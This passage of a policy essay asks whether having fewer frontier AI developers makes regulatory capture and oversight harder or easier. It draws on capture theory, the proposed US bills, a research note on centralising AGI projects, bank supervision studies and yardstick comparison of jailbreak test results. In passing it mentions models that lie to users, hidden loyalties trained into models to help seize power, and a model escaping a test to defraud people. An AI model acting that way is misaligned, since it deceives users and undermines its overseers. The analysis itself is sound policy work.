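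Other organised groups sometimes lobby on the public's behalf. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They were protecting their own powers, a reason to act that an ordinary household lacks. Whether concentrated industries actually gain more from lobbying is an empirical question for a later section.

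### What an agency's silence is worth

Even under a strict rule, an agency can protect a firm by withholding what it finds. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). Their model has Congress, an agency and a regulated firm whose costs may be high or low. The firm knows its costs, but Congress doesn't. Congress has to allow enough revenue to keep a high-cost firm in business, so a low-cost firm can pretend to have high costs and keep the difference.

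Congress relies on the agency to find out. Sometimes the agency obtains proof that costs are low, and sometimes it learns nothing. It can hide proof but cannot forge it. If it reports the proof, Congress cuts the firm's revenue and the firm loses its extra profit, which we can call R. The firm would therefore give up to R for the agency's silence. It can rarely hand over cash, though, and indirect favours cost a firm more than they are worth to the official who receives them. If a favour worth one dollar to the official costs the firm k dollars, the best offer the firm can make is worth R/k. Congress can beat that offer by paying the agency a reward, s, for reporting what it finds, as long as

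s ≥ R/k

For an AI developer, the secret might be a test result showing that a model's safeguards fail. Suppose that reporting it would delay a release and cost the developer $500 million, and that k is 2. The developer could then make silence worth up to $250 million to the officials who know, and Congress would have to promise them as much to get them to report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid outside informants very large sums, but its own staff cannot claim such payments, and voters would probably object if inspectors could get rich by doing their jobs.

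Laffont and Tirole's other solution is for Congress to reduce R by choosing rules under which the firm has less to lose when the truth comes out, even if those rules are worse in other ways. In their model, this means giving the firm a weaker incentive to cut its costs. An AI law might impose a two-week delay after a failed test instead of a long ban. The developer would then have less reason to buy silence, but also less reason to build good safeguards. Under either solution, the public gives something up to get honest reporting, and it gives up more as the firm's stake grows.

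The model has only one firm, so it has to be extended to compare different numbers of developers. Suppose that ten developers each have $50 million at stake, instead of one having $500 million. Securing a report then takes a reward of $25 million rather than $250 million. If the agency is as likely to find proof at each of the ten as it was at the one, Congress expects to pay the same total. Having fewer firms therefore makes capture harder to prevent only if the reward for a single report is limited. A limit is plausible, since a government that could just about defend paying an inspector $25 million might find $250 million impossible to defend. The problem comes from the size of a developer's stake, so one very large developer in a field of many could have the same effect.

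The model also leaves out things that make bribery harder. A developer usually has to silence several inspectors and trust its own employees, any of whom could go to the press. An official who takes a bribe risks prison. The more realistic danger is that officials depend on the developers in ways that no law forbids.

### Depending on the developers

Officials often need an industry's help to understand what they regulate. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who argues that agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively, which is one reason they turn to industry experts.

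Lawmakers have the same difficulty. After the press obtained Anthropic's draft bill, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, wrote that policymakers had understandably wanted to see what its ideas would look like in a bill. He said Anthropic had therefore put them into legislative language and shared the result with a few congressional offices. The blogger thezvi reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

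A first draft can influence the final law even if lawmakers change a lot of it and, as in this account, nobody puts pressure on anyone. Cimino says that Anthropic wanted the Commerce Department to be able to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with an independent evaluator's assessment to back the request. Someone drafting solely for the public might have let the agency block the model first and defend its decision in court afterwards. Lawmakers who start from Anthropic's version may spend their time adjusting the court procedure and never consider letting the agency act first. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, says that industry has no need to capture such regulations because big business created them.

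Agencies also depend on developers for data. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping a separate policy that it takes more seriously. He doubts that a legal requirement to publish risk reports could stop a determined developer from gaming them. An agency can be misled without being captured. Capture begins when it asks gentler questions because it fears losing access, and each developer's cooperation matters more when there are few of them. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, cannot compel anyone to share a model. If one developer stopped cooperating, the institute would lose access to a quarter of a field of four but only a twelfth of a field of twelve, so it could more easily be blunt with developers in the larger field.

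The prospect of a job with a developer may also make officials lenient, especially when there are few developers. An official who knows how to evaluate frontier models has few possible employers outside government. An official who offends one of four developers might lose a quarter of those potential employers, compared with a twentieth if there were twenty developers. But the prospect of a job can also make an official work harder. A developer may want to hire an inspector who found a flaw everyone else missed, especially if it was in a rival's model. Dal Bó's review of the capture literature discusses theoretical models in which future jobs encourage leniency and others in which they encourage officials to build expertise. Leniency seems more likely when companies hire for contacts, and expertise when they hire for technical skill.

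### Compliance costs and small firms

David Sacks has been making the entry-barrier claim for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that threatened American start-ups, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he said the proposed AI version of FINRA would really be a government regulator that tests and approves models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and argued that models would have to wait while China moved ahead.

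Waiting for approval can hurt a small company more than the paperwork does. If approval takes six months, a start-up that spends $5 million a month and has nothing else to sell would use up $30 million, possibly most of what it has raised, before its first sale, and could go bankrupt. A large developer might lose far more revenue in those six months, but it could keep selling its previous model and lose only part of a year's growth.

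The usual reply is that the law can exempt small companies. When critics accuse Anthropic of capture, it points to the exemptions in bills it has supported. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, would have covered developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, with the heaviest duties only for those earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act in the US House uses the same computing threshold. Few start-ups would have to file anything under either bill.

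Sacks replies that start-ups will not stay below the threshold. 24/7 Wall St. quotes his warning that Anthropic's draft, which sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A rough calculation supports his concern. At the chip speed assumed in the previous section, 10²⁵ operations take one chip about 2.8 million hours, which would cost about $8 million at $3 an hour. The same assumptions give about $80 million for 10²⁶ and $800 million for 10²⁷. These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, but they suggest that a well-funded start-up could already cross the lowest threshold, and more will as computing gets cheaper.

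Adding a revenue test, as Anthropic's June framework does, mostly solves this, provided the law covers only companies that meet both tests. A law that covered companies meeting either one would still include a start-up that earned little but bought a lot of computing.

The response to the Utah bill suggests that costs to start-ups are only part of the objection. The bill's thresholds spared nearly every small firm, but Broadband Breakfast reports that in February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill unfixable. The administration may have objected to states regulating AI at all. That position is legitimate, but defending it requires a different argument from the one about start-ups.

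A law could still harm exempt companies indirectly. Many start-ups build their products on frontier models, so delaying a model's release delays their products too. But start-ups also suffer when there is no law. When officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models in June, its customers had almost no time to find a replacement. A slower but predictable approval process might have been easier to plan around.

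Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks that even if the rules apply only to frontier companies, those companies can still write them and keep others from joining them. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about how to align AI but never discusses how to align the officials who would control it.

Olson's condition helps to explain why Le Pogam might be right. If a law covers forty developers, all of them have a reason to care about its details. If an exemption reduces that number to four, the exempt start-ups have much less reason to spend money on lobbying, and the four remaining firms are few enough for one of them to pay for it alone. The exemption protects small companies from compliance costs, but it may also leave the largest companies as the main lobbyists. Start-ups would still have some interest in the law, as customers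 of the frontier developers or as companies that hope to become one, and their investors might lobby for them too, but the obligations would fall on other companies.

### Concentrated firms and conflicting remedies

Other critics worry more about the companies' size than about the rules. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that a few companies control much of the computing, data and distribution that AI depends on, and that this economic power gives them political power.

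Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, reaches a similar view from the free-market side. His essay for the Civitas Institute, *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026), argues that a smaller market is easier to capture, and that it makes no difference to the public whether mergers or regulation protect the companies. He also warns that governments must be careful not to drive a concentrated industry out of business, which is a form of the indispensability problem.

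Frazier relies on two historical examples, and neither fits his argument very well. He notes that in the 1880s Western Union dominated the American telegraph and charged 38 cents for ten words, while twenty words cost 25 cents in England. He attributes the lower price to a more competitive European system. But the British Post Office had taken over the country's inland telegraphs in 1870 and ran them as a state monopoly, so the comparison supports public ownership at least as well as it supports competition.

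His second example is the drug industry, where he says costly trials and long reviews have made "upstart drug developers" a contradiction in terms. Small biotechnology companies still discover many new drugs, but they often sell or license them to large companies before the most expensive trials. Strict approval rules seem to have changed what small companies do more than whether they exist. AI start-ups could similarly invent new methods and sell them to the few developers that can get a model through the tests. That would preserve much of the innovation but leave the market concentrated.

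The critics propose conflicting remedies because they disagree about whether concentration or regulation comes first. Sacks wants no approval agency, since he expects the big developers to control it. Open Markets and AI Now want government to use more power, including antitrust law, against the big companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency to enforce safety testing and encourage competition. Sacks would see this agency as the DMV he warned about. Ramzanali and Lenhart would reply that doing nothing leaves the companies as powerful as they are now and more able to defeat the next attempt at regulation.

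Frazier tries to avoid the dilemma by proposing ways to help new developers enter the market. He suggests that governments open up large datasets, support shared research as the US government did for American chipmakers through the Sematech consortium, and build public computing centres such as California's planned CalCompute. He also speaks well of laws like SB 53 that inform customers about safety. These measures wouldn't need an approval agency, but they might not add many frontier developers. On the rough figures above, a public centre would have to give one user about $800 million of computing for a single leading model, though it could help many more companies work somewhat behind the frontier. Firms also lobby for public money, as Stigler pointed out.

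More developers would also stretch the agency's staff, as the previous section describes. Frazier concedes that more labs may make loss of control or the theft of model weights more likely, but he accepts this because he considers the harms of concentration certain and those of new technology only possible. This reasoning is weak because two industries' histories can't show that stagnation is certain, and even a certain loss of innovation might be preferable to a small chance of catastrophe. The comparison depends on how large each harm would be, which he doesn't estimate.

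Dickinson would rely on courts. He thinks the general law of negligence, contract and fraud can deal with most harms from AI, and that Congress rarely needs to write special rules for a technology. This system would be harder for a developer to capture, because there is no single agency to win over and judges hear cases about every kind of business. But courts generally act after someone has suffered harm, which is too late if the harm is a pandemic. Amodei wants both liability and AI laws. In passages that thezvi quotes, he says that compliance with an AI law should not protect a company from liability, and that liability alone will not ensure safety.

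### When rivals want different rules

Olson's argument applies to benefits that firms share, but frontier developers compete fiercely, and a rule that helps one may hurt another. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei first proposed slowing frontier development, Anthropic was winning the AI race, had just reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown would suit a leader better than its pursuers, whatever the leader's motives for proposing one.

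The other developers have not all backed Amodei. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes them as more detailed and more explicit about limits than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. Such disagreement helps a regulator, because a company that expects to lose from a rule will readily tell officials what is wrong with it.

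But one firm can still get its way in a divided industry. Suppose a rule would bring the leading developer $300 million and cost each of its three rivals $100 million, and that lobbying on either side costs $150 million. The leader will lobby for the rule. No rival will fight it alone, although together they stand to lose as much as the leader gains. If there were only one rival, it would lose the whole $300 million and would fight. People who cite Olson against concentration tend to overlook that having few firms can make it easier to organise opposition to a rule as well as support for it.

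Rival developers also agree on some policies. Google DeepMind's Hassabis proposed the FINRA-style body, and Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised it. According to *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026), Congress had already written the antitrust bill that the AI companies asked for by mid-September. Companies that operate nationwide would generally find one federal standard easier to follow than fifty state ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, made that case partly on behalf of small businesses, which he said could bear particularly heavy costs from inconsistent laws. His association's members include some of the largest technology companies.

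Neither agreement among rivals nor a weak rule proves capture, because a politician may already believe, without any lobbying, that the companies are responsible for making AI safe. Saunders describes how Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said so on television in September.

The small-numbers claim is strongest for details that all the developers agree on and few voters notice, such as who chooses and pays the evaluator. It is weaker for prominent questions that divide the developers, such as a speed limit on development. Federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, falls somewhere in between. Amodei's November essay would leave states freer than Anthropic's draft bill would, which is part of what Sacks means when he contrasts Amodei's "high-minded words" with the work of his lobbyists. But Cimino says that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any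 bill that doesn't constrain regulation. If so, part of the pressure to override state laws comes from lawmakers themselves and could continue even if Anthropic stopped asking for preemption.

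## The case that institutions matter more than the number of developers

Two countries with four frontier developers each could have very different oversight. Inspectors in one might have good pay, legal access to unreleased models and the power to stop a training run, while inspectors in the other might depend on whatever the companies chose to send them. Some researchers conclude that governments should worry less about the number of developers and more about the institutions that oversee them. One detailed argument for this view starts from an extreme case in which the US government would leave the West with a single developer.

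### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines plans to centralise the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Davidson and Hadshar, who wrote it, call it a rough research note. Centralising here means merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. Either would need heavy US government involvement and might amount to nationalisation.

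A single Western project would have no Western rival to beat, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety, but Davidson and Hadshar suspect that the gain would be modest. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition also sometimes favours safety, as when a company publishes safety research to look more responsible than its rivals, or when customers prefer a safer model. Customer preference looks like a weak safeguard, however. In the online discussion of the note, one critic observed that many consumers, the critic included, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied to them. A defender of the note agreed that this was a small piece of evidence against relying on consumer pressure.

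The effect on competition with China could go either way. Pooling American chips in one project might lengthen the American lead, which would give the project time to slow down before the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to hold the United States back by blockading Taiwan. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic, and if the government had set it up to beat China, pausing it would be politically hard.

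Davidson and Hadshar are also unsure whether a single project would improve information security, which here mainly means preventing theft of a model's trained parameters. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But it would also attract more determined attacks, and it might be very large. In their example, the government replaces three companies of 100 staff each with one project of 1,000 staff, any of whom could leak.

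A critic in the discussion put made-up numbers on the opposite worry. Suppose that attackers have a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model from a single project. Against three projects they would have to divide their effort, so suppose that the chance at each is 33 per cent. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.67³ ≈ 0.70

On these assumptions, three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance at each fell to about 21 per cent, and ten only if it fell to about 7 per cent. The reply was that security only has to be good enough for the risk, and that the US government could probably give between two and five projects the second-highest level of protection on a common five-level scale, and perhaps the highest.

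Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that centralising would concentrate power. A single project would command more resources than any of the companies it replaced. No competitor would push it to sell its best models, so everyone else might get only weaker ones. No rival could expose its malpractice, and it would get more of a president's limited attention. Its leaders could train hidden loyalties into the models, so that the models subtly favoured them, and at worst use those models to seize power. A government could require the project to share access or ban it from lobbying, but Davidson and Hadshar have seen no plan they consider nearly robust enough.

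Their best guess, which they hold very tentatively, is that centralising is probably net bad because of the risks from concentrated power. Their strongest view is that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. The guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) is below 10 per cent. Somebody with a much higher estimate might accept more concentration in return for fewer accidents.

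Davidson and Hadshar's second conclusion is that how well either arrangement is designed and regulated matters much more than which one is chosen. Suppose, with invented scores out of 100, that several well-regulated projects score 70 and several badly regulated ones 20, while a well-designed single project scores 60 and a badly designed one 10. Moving from one project to several then adds 10 points, and moving from bad institutions to good ones adds 50. They give no such figures, and their conclusion is a judgement, not the output of a model. One commenter agreed, adding the practical reason that the president and a few close advisers would decide whether to centralise, while lower-level officials, whom outsiders can reach more easily, would work out how the project ran.

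### From three developers to ten

The note compares one project with several, but the choice governments face is closer to three versus ten, and much of the note's case against centralising doesn't apply there. The harm from centralising comes largely from losing the last rival. A customer who distrusts one of three developers can already go to two others, so adding seven more would help less than adding the second did. Someone who appears to be one of the note's two authors later replied in the discussion that two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

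Risks that come with each additional project do carry over. The theft calculation is one example. The same critic made a similar argument about accidents, comparing the development of AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which some balls are disastrous. If each project independently has a 5 per cent chance of building a disastrously misaligned system, the risk of at least one such system is 14 per cent with three projects and 40 per cent with ten.

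One author replied that success can spread as well as failure. A single responsible developer might find a reliable way to align its models, or produce such convincing evidence of danger that the others change course. If each developer has a 40 per cent chance of finding a method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 per cent with three developers and over 99 per cent with ten. But developers use similar techniques, so their successes and failures are unlikely to be independent. Adding developers would therefore probably change the chances of both success and failure by less than calculated.

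Finding a method is also not enough, because the company that finds it may prefer to keep it secret. Sharing it, the critic pointed out, would give valuable intellectual property to competitors. A regulator with the right powers could make the successful developer share its method, and could stop the others from continuing until they used it. Ten developers might be safer than three under such a regulator, but otherwise the extra seven would mostly add ways for something to go wrong.

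The critic thought that regulation this strict would amount to centralisation, since one body would decide who could train which models. The author disagreed, because the note defines a centralised world as one in which a single project does all the pretraining, and an agency that can refuse permission to ten companies still doesn't own or operate their models. The distinction is sound, but it shows that the number of developers is a poor guide to how many people can stop a model from being trained.

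### A monopoly confined to pretraining

The discussion also produced a hybrid of the two arrangements. One project would do all the pretraining, assess the resulting models for catastrophic risks, and do only as much further training as those two jobs required. The law would bar it from every other activity, and officials would monitor it closely. More than five private companies would then adapt its models, build products and compete to sell them.

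Under this plan the project could not charge the public monopoly prices, lobby politicians or use its best models to influence voters. Only the project could increase the computing power used for pretraining, so Western developers would stop racing to scale it up, although the race with China could continue. An overseer would have one pretraining operation to learn about, and customers could still choose among suppliers. The proposal acknowledges that someone still has to show that the project's power could be limited in practice.

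Davidson and Hadshar's own objection to safeguards on a single project applies here. They write that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. A developer with rivals loses customers if it sells poor models, whatever the government's policy. The pretraining project would stay out of other businesses only as long as officials kept and enforced the ban. Companies that adapted its models could complain, but they couldn't switch to another supplier.

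American telephone history suggests how long such a ban might last. When AT&T broke up in 1984, a court decree barred its former local companies, which kept their local monopolies, from selling most long-distance calls. Twelve years later, in 1996, Congress let them back in on condition that they opened their networks to competitors. A ban of that length might cover the riskiest period of AI development. But a project that held the world's most capable AI could use it to do research or plan a political campaign, which a local telephone company could not do with its network. The same history also weakens the contrast between policy and competition. In 2005 SBC, one of the local companies, bought AT&T itself with the regulators' approval. Competition also depends partly on policy, because it lasts only while governments are willing to block mergers, though ending it usually takes a willing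 buyer and seller as well.

The hybrid has a technical problem too. Developers now get much of a model's ability from post-training, which follows pretraining and can include rewarding the model for solving problems correctly. If the private companies could spend freely on post-training, they could race each other at that stage, and an overseer would have to inspect all of them as well as the project. If the law limited their post-training, they would have less to compete on.

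### Competing regulators

Another way to avoid a single point of control is to have more than one regulator, as Dean Ball proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that people who distrust monopolies everywhere else rarely question the government's monopoly on regulation. Frontier developers might capture a central agency. Doctors, lawyers, universities and media companies whose work AI threatens might also capture it, since they could all lobby the same office for rules that slowed AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review its output. Congress might also underfund the agency. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. He says it lacks adequate funding and modern computer systems, even though the controls often have bipartisan support.

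Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license technically credible private bodies that could show they were independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose to seek certification from one of them, which would audit it once a year. A certified developer would get a safe harbour from tort liability, which covers negligence and similar wrongs. If a customer misused the model and harmed someone, the victim could no longer sue the developer. The safe harbour would not protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Nor would it cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as a system that escaped from a test and defrauded strangers.

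Developers would be tempted to pick the most lenient body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations. Every developer the body had certified would then lose its safe harbour, including those that had done nothing wrong. A careful developer would therefore want to avoid a lax body with careless clients.

This threat is harder to use when there are few developers. If all four frontier companies chose the same body, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, and the commission might hesitate. If twenty developers were spread over five bodies, the commission could revoke one licence without affecting most of the industry. A body with only one or two clients would also lose much of its income if one left.

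The commission would still be a central body open to capture. Ball tries to make it less worth capturing by letting it issue and revoke licenses and conduct investigations, but not write broad rules. For the private bodies, he suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. These rules would help, but a strict cap might leave a body with too few people who know how to test a frontier model.

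The plan also depends on developers fearing lawsuits enough to want protection from them. Amodei has said that compliance with an AI law should not shield a company from liability. If Congress took that view, developers would have much less reason to join. As a compromise, Ball suggests that certification create only a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut in court. He accepts that some companies might then stay out.

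### Fair process as a limit on power

Amodei made his own version of the institutional argument in a reply on X to the investor Gavin Baker on Saturday, 15 August 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He rejected the idea that AI must either be concentrated in the hands of a few companies and politicians through regulation or be distributed widely. He wrote that people who equate regulation with capture often underrate "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes".

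His analogy is with courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. The analogy is useful because a court is a central authority that can still disperse power. The judge has to apply a known rule and give reasons, both sides can argue, and the loser can appeal to other judges. An AI agency would have these features only if a statute provided them. The officials who made Anthropic withdraw two models in June also acted for a public institution, but they had no published standard to apply. While nobody agrees on how much risk from a model is acceptable, even a well-designed agency would have to use a lot of discretion, so its decisions would depend heavily on who worked there.

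Amodei also notes that laws such as California's SB 53 exempt smaller companies, and says that the federal testing Anthropic supports would be more rigorous for frontier models than for less advanced ones. Such rules need not entrench the largest companies, but enforcement could still be unfair if the companies that remain covered, including the one Amodei runs, influenced how officials carried it out.

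In the same post, Amodei also argues that AI tends to concentrate power whether or not anyone regulates it, because models improve as developers use more computing power on them. He adds that open-weight models only shift some of that power to whoever has the most chips. If he is right, the institutional view is stronger, because a government could merge frontier developers but would struggle to create many new ones. It would have far more control over the quality of its inspectors, courts and evaluators.

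### When the number of developers affects the institutions

So far the argument has treated the number of developers and the quality of institutions as independent. If they aren't, the invented scores from earlier can favour a single project. With a 50 per cent chance of good institutions in either case, several projects have an expected score of 45 and a single project 35. Suppose instead that the government has an 80 per cent chance of running a single project well but only a 30 per cent chance of regulating several well. The expected score then rises to 50 for a single project and falls to 35 for several. Good institutions still add 50 points, but a government that wanted them would have to start by choosing the number of projects. If the probabilities were reversed, several projects would have a much larger lead than they did at 50 per cent.

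Forethought concedes part of this, noting that good versions of both arrangements are probably correlated because both depend on the US government doing its job well. That alone would not undermine the note's second conclusion, since a competent government would improve either arrangement. The conclusion is more doubtful if the number of developers itself affects the government's competence, and there are reasons to expect effects in both directions. In the earlier staffing example, an agency with 120 staff-years could spend 22 on scrutinising each of four developers but only 2 on each of twelve. But Congress sets the agency's budget, and four companies would find it easier than twelve to organise a campaign to reduce it. If they got the budget halved, the agency would still have 7 staff-years for each of them. They would have to get it cut by two-thirds to reduce that to 2, the same as with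 twelve developers and full funding, although lobbying for a lenient director might serve them just as well.

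## Whether overseers learn more when there are fewer developers to watch

The case for having fewer developers assumes that an agency would give each one more attention and that the extra attention would help. Economists have studied both ideas in banking, where supervisors have decades of experience overseeing both large and small numbers of firms. There is fairly good evidence that more attention helps, but weak evidence that having fewer firms does.

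### Attention and concentration in banking

Comparing closely watched banks with other banks would be misleading, because supervisors spend the most time on banks already in trouble. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by using differences in bank size between the US Federal Reserve's twelve geographic districts. Each district has its own supervisors, and the boundaries have stayed the same since 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had assets of $2.6 trillion, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A medium-sized bank can therefore rank much higher by size in one district than it would in another.

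Supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014 show that banks at the top of a district's list received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity, performance and risk rating would predict. Hirtle and colleagues then used data from 1991 to 2014 to match each top bank with two similar banks from other districts that were not at the top of their own lists. The top banks' share of troubled loans was about 25 per cent lower, and their earnings varied about 40 per cent less. They grew as fast as the others and made similar profits. The gap in risk was widest during downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage.

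The difference in bad loans is only weakly significant, though the evidence for a difference in earnings is stronger. Banks that are large for their district might have some other advantage, such as loyal local customers, that the matching missed. The study also doesn't show what the supervisors did to make the banks safer. The comparison leaves out the very largest banks, because no similar bank elsewhere ranked low enough to match them. The largest bank that remained had just under $100 billion in assets. Frontier developers probably have more in common with the banks that were left out.

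More importantly, the study compares amounts of attention, not numbers of banks. The Federal Reserve supervised a few banks closely while also supervising many others. The top five banks in a district received almost twice as many hours of supervision as those ranked sixth to ninth, after allowing for their characteristics. So an agency that oversees many firms can still watch some of them closely, but the lower-ranked firms may then take more risk, as the matched banks did. An AI agency that concentrated on four of twelve developers should expect something similar from the other eight.

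*Bank Concentration and Fragility* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2007) found that countries with more concentrated banking had fewer crises. The chapter, a companion to *Bank concentration, competition, and crises* (2006), covers 69 countries and 47 banking crises from 1980 to 1997. It measures concentration as the share of a country's banking assets that its three largest banks hold. For a typical country, a rise in concentration of one standard deviation went with a fall of about one percentage point in the yearly chance of a crisis, from an average of 4 per cent.

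Beck and colleagues tested whether concentration helps because supervisors can monitor a few large banks more easily than many small ones. If so, adding the number of banks to their statistical model should remove most of concentration's apparent benefit. When they added it, the estimated benefit became less certain but no smaller, and the number of banks had no significant effect of its own. Adding legal limits on banks' activities, which should make banks simpler to supervise, didn't remove the benefit either.

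Diversification better explained why concentrated banking systems were more stable. Once the statistical model included the size of the economy, a rough measure of how widely banks can spread their loans, the link between concentration and stability was no longer significant. A frontier AI developer gets no comparable protection from being large. A bank with loans in twenty industries can survive a slump in one, but a developer with twenty products may have built them all on the same AI model, so one flaw could affect them all. The banking finding is therefore a poor guide to a concentrated AI industry.

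The chapter still doesn't rule out that supervisors benefit from having fewer banks to watch. Beck and colleagues call their evidence on monitoring exploratory, and the number of banks is a crude measure of how hard supervision is. Fewer banks might save supervisors time, but larger banks might take longer to understand, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. In a footnote, they add that concentration might help more where people with monitoring skills are scarce. This resembles the argument about AI experts, but the chapter doesn't test it. A crisis is also an indirect measure of what supervisors know, because a supervisor can understand a problem and still defer to the bank.

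### What comparison reveals

Each firm's results help an overseer interpret the others', so the overseer loses information when firms disappear. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, the economist Andrei Shleifer (1985) applied this idea to monopolies that have little reason to cut their costs. He proposed yardstick competition, in which the price a regulated firm receives depends on the costs of similar firms. The firm therefore keeps what it saves and can't pass the cost of waste on to its customers. Shleifer noted that Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, already paid hospitals in much this way, at rates that depended on the patient's diagnosis.

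An AI regulator can interpret a developer's test results by comparing them with those of other developers. Suppose a new jailbreaking technique appears, and the regulator asks each developer how often the technique defeats its safeguards. The answer depends on how strong the technique is, which is the same for everyone, how good the developer's safeguards are, and luck, such as which test questions the developer happened to choose. If one developer reports a failure rate of 8 per cent, the regulator can't tell from that figure alone whether the technique is unusually strong or the safeguards are unusually weak. If the other developers report an average of 3 per cent, weak safeguards become the more likely explanation.

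The strength of the technique drops out when the agency subtracts the others' average from one developer's result. What remains is the difference in safeguards plus some noise. If the noise in each report is independent and has variance σ², the noise in the comparison has variance

σ²(1 + 1/(n − 1))

where n is the number of developers. The variance is 2σ² with two developers and 1.25σ² with five, and it can never fall below σ². With one developer there is nothing to compare.

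Suppose the noise in each report is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and all developers have equally good safeguards. A given developer would then come out at least 5 points above the others' average about 4 per cent of the time in a field of two, 1.3 per cent in a field of five and 0.8 per cent in a field of twelve. Going from five developers to twelve therefore improves the comparison only slightly. With only two, the agency would also be unsure which developer is unusual, since a 5-point gap could mean that one has poor safeguards or that the other has excellent ones.

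Comparing developers also brings in the noise from the other reports. It is therefore worth doing only if the agency's uncertainty about the shared condition, measured as a variance, exceeds σ²/(n − 1). With two developers, this threshold equals the noise variance of a single report, and with five it is a quarter of that. An agency that had already measured the technique's strength in its own laboratory would gain little from the comparison. A good public testing laboratory can therefore replace some of the information lost when developers merge.

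All this assumes that developers' errors are independent. Frontier developers read the same papers and use similar tests, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose every developer uses a test that misses half of all safeguard failures. Their reports would all overstate how safe their models are, and comparing them wouldn't reveal this, because the comparison cancels out the shared error along with the strength of the technique. The agency could correctly identify the safest developer and still not realise that even that developer's model was unsafe.

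Averaging the reports doesn't solve this. The table shows how much noise remains when an agency averages them to estimate the shared condition, both when their errors are independent and when they have a correlation of 0.5.

| Number of developers | Noise when comparing one with the rest (independent errors) | Noise in the average (independent errors) | Noise in the average (correlation of 0.5) |
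|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No comparison possible | σ² | σ² |
| 2 | 2σ² | 0.50σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 5 | 1.25σ² | 0.20σ² | 0.60σ² |
| 12 | 1.09σ² | 0.08σ² | 0.54σ² |

With correlated errors, the variance with even a hundred developers would still be about half that of a single report. The agency could learn more from one developer with a different method than from ten that copy each other. An agency that wants to benefit from comparing developers should therefore be careful about requiring them all to use the same test. A common test makes results easier to compare, but any flaw in it would affect every report. Running one standard test alongside each developer's own methods would keep some of the ease of comparison and some of the protection against shared flaws.

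Firms can also defeat comparison by colluding. Suppose two hospitals each spend $10,000 on an operation and each receives the other's cost as its payment. If one hospital spends $11,000, it still receives $10,000 and loses the difference. If both agree to spend $11,000, both recover the full amount. Developers could similarly agree to describe a certain kind of test failure as normal, so that none looked worse than the rest. As in the cartel model described earlier, such an agreement is harder to sustain with more members. This may be a better reason to prefer twelve developers to five than the small gain in statistical precision.

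Shleifer's yardstick comparison also needs firms that are similar, or that differ in ways the regulator can observe and allow for. It is harder to apply to AI developers because their models have different uses and their most important differences may be in training methods they keep secret. With a single developer, an agency could still compare each new model with the previous one. But testing methods change and attackers improve between models, so the agency would have difficulty telling whether a different result reflected a change in the developer's care.

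### Testing a rival's models

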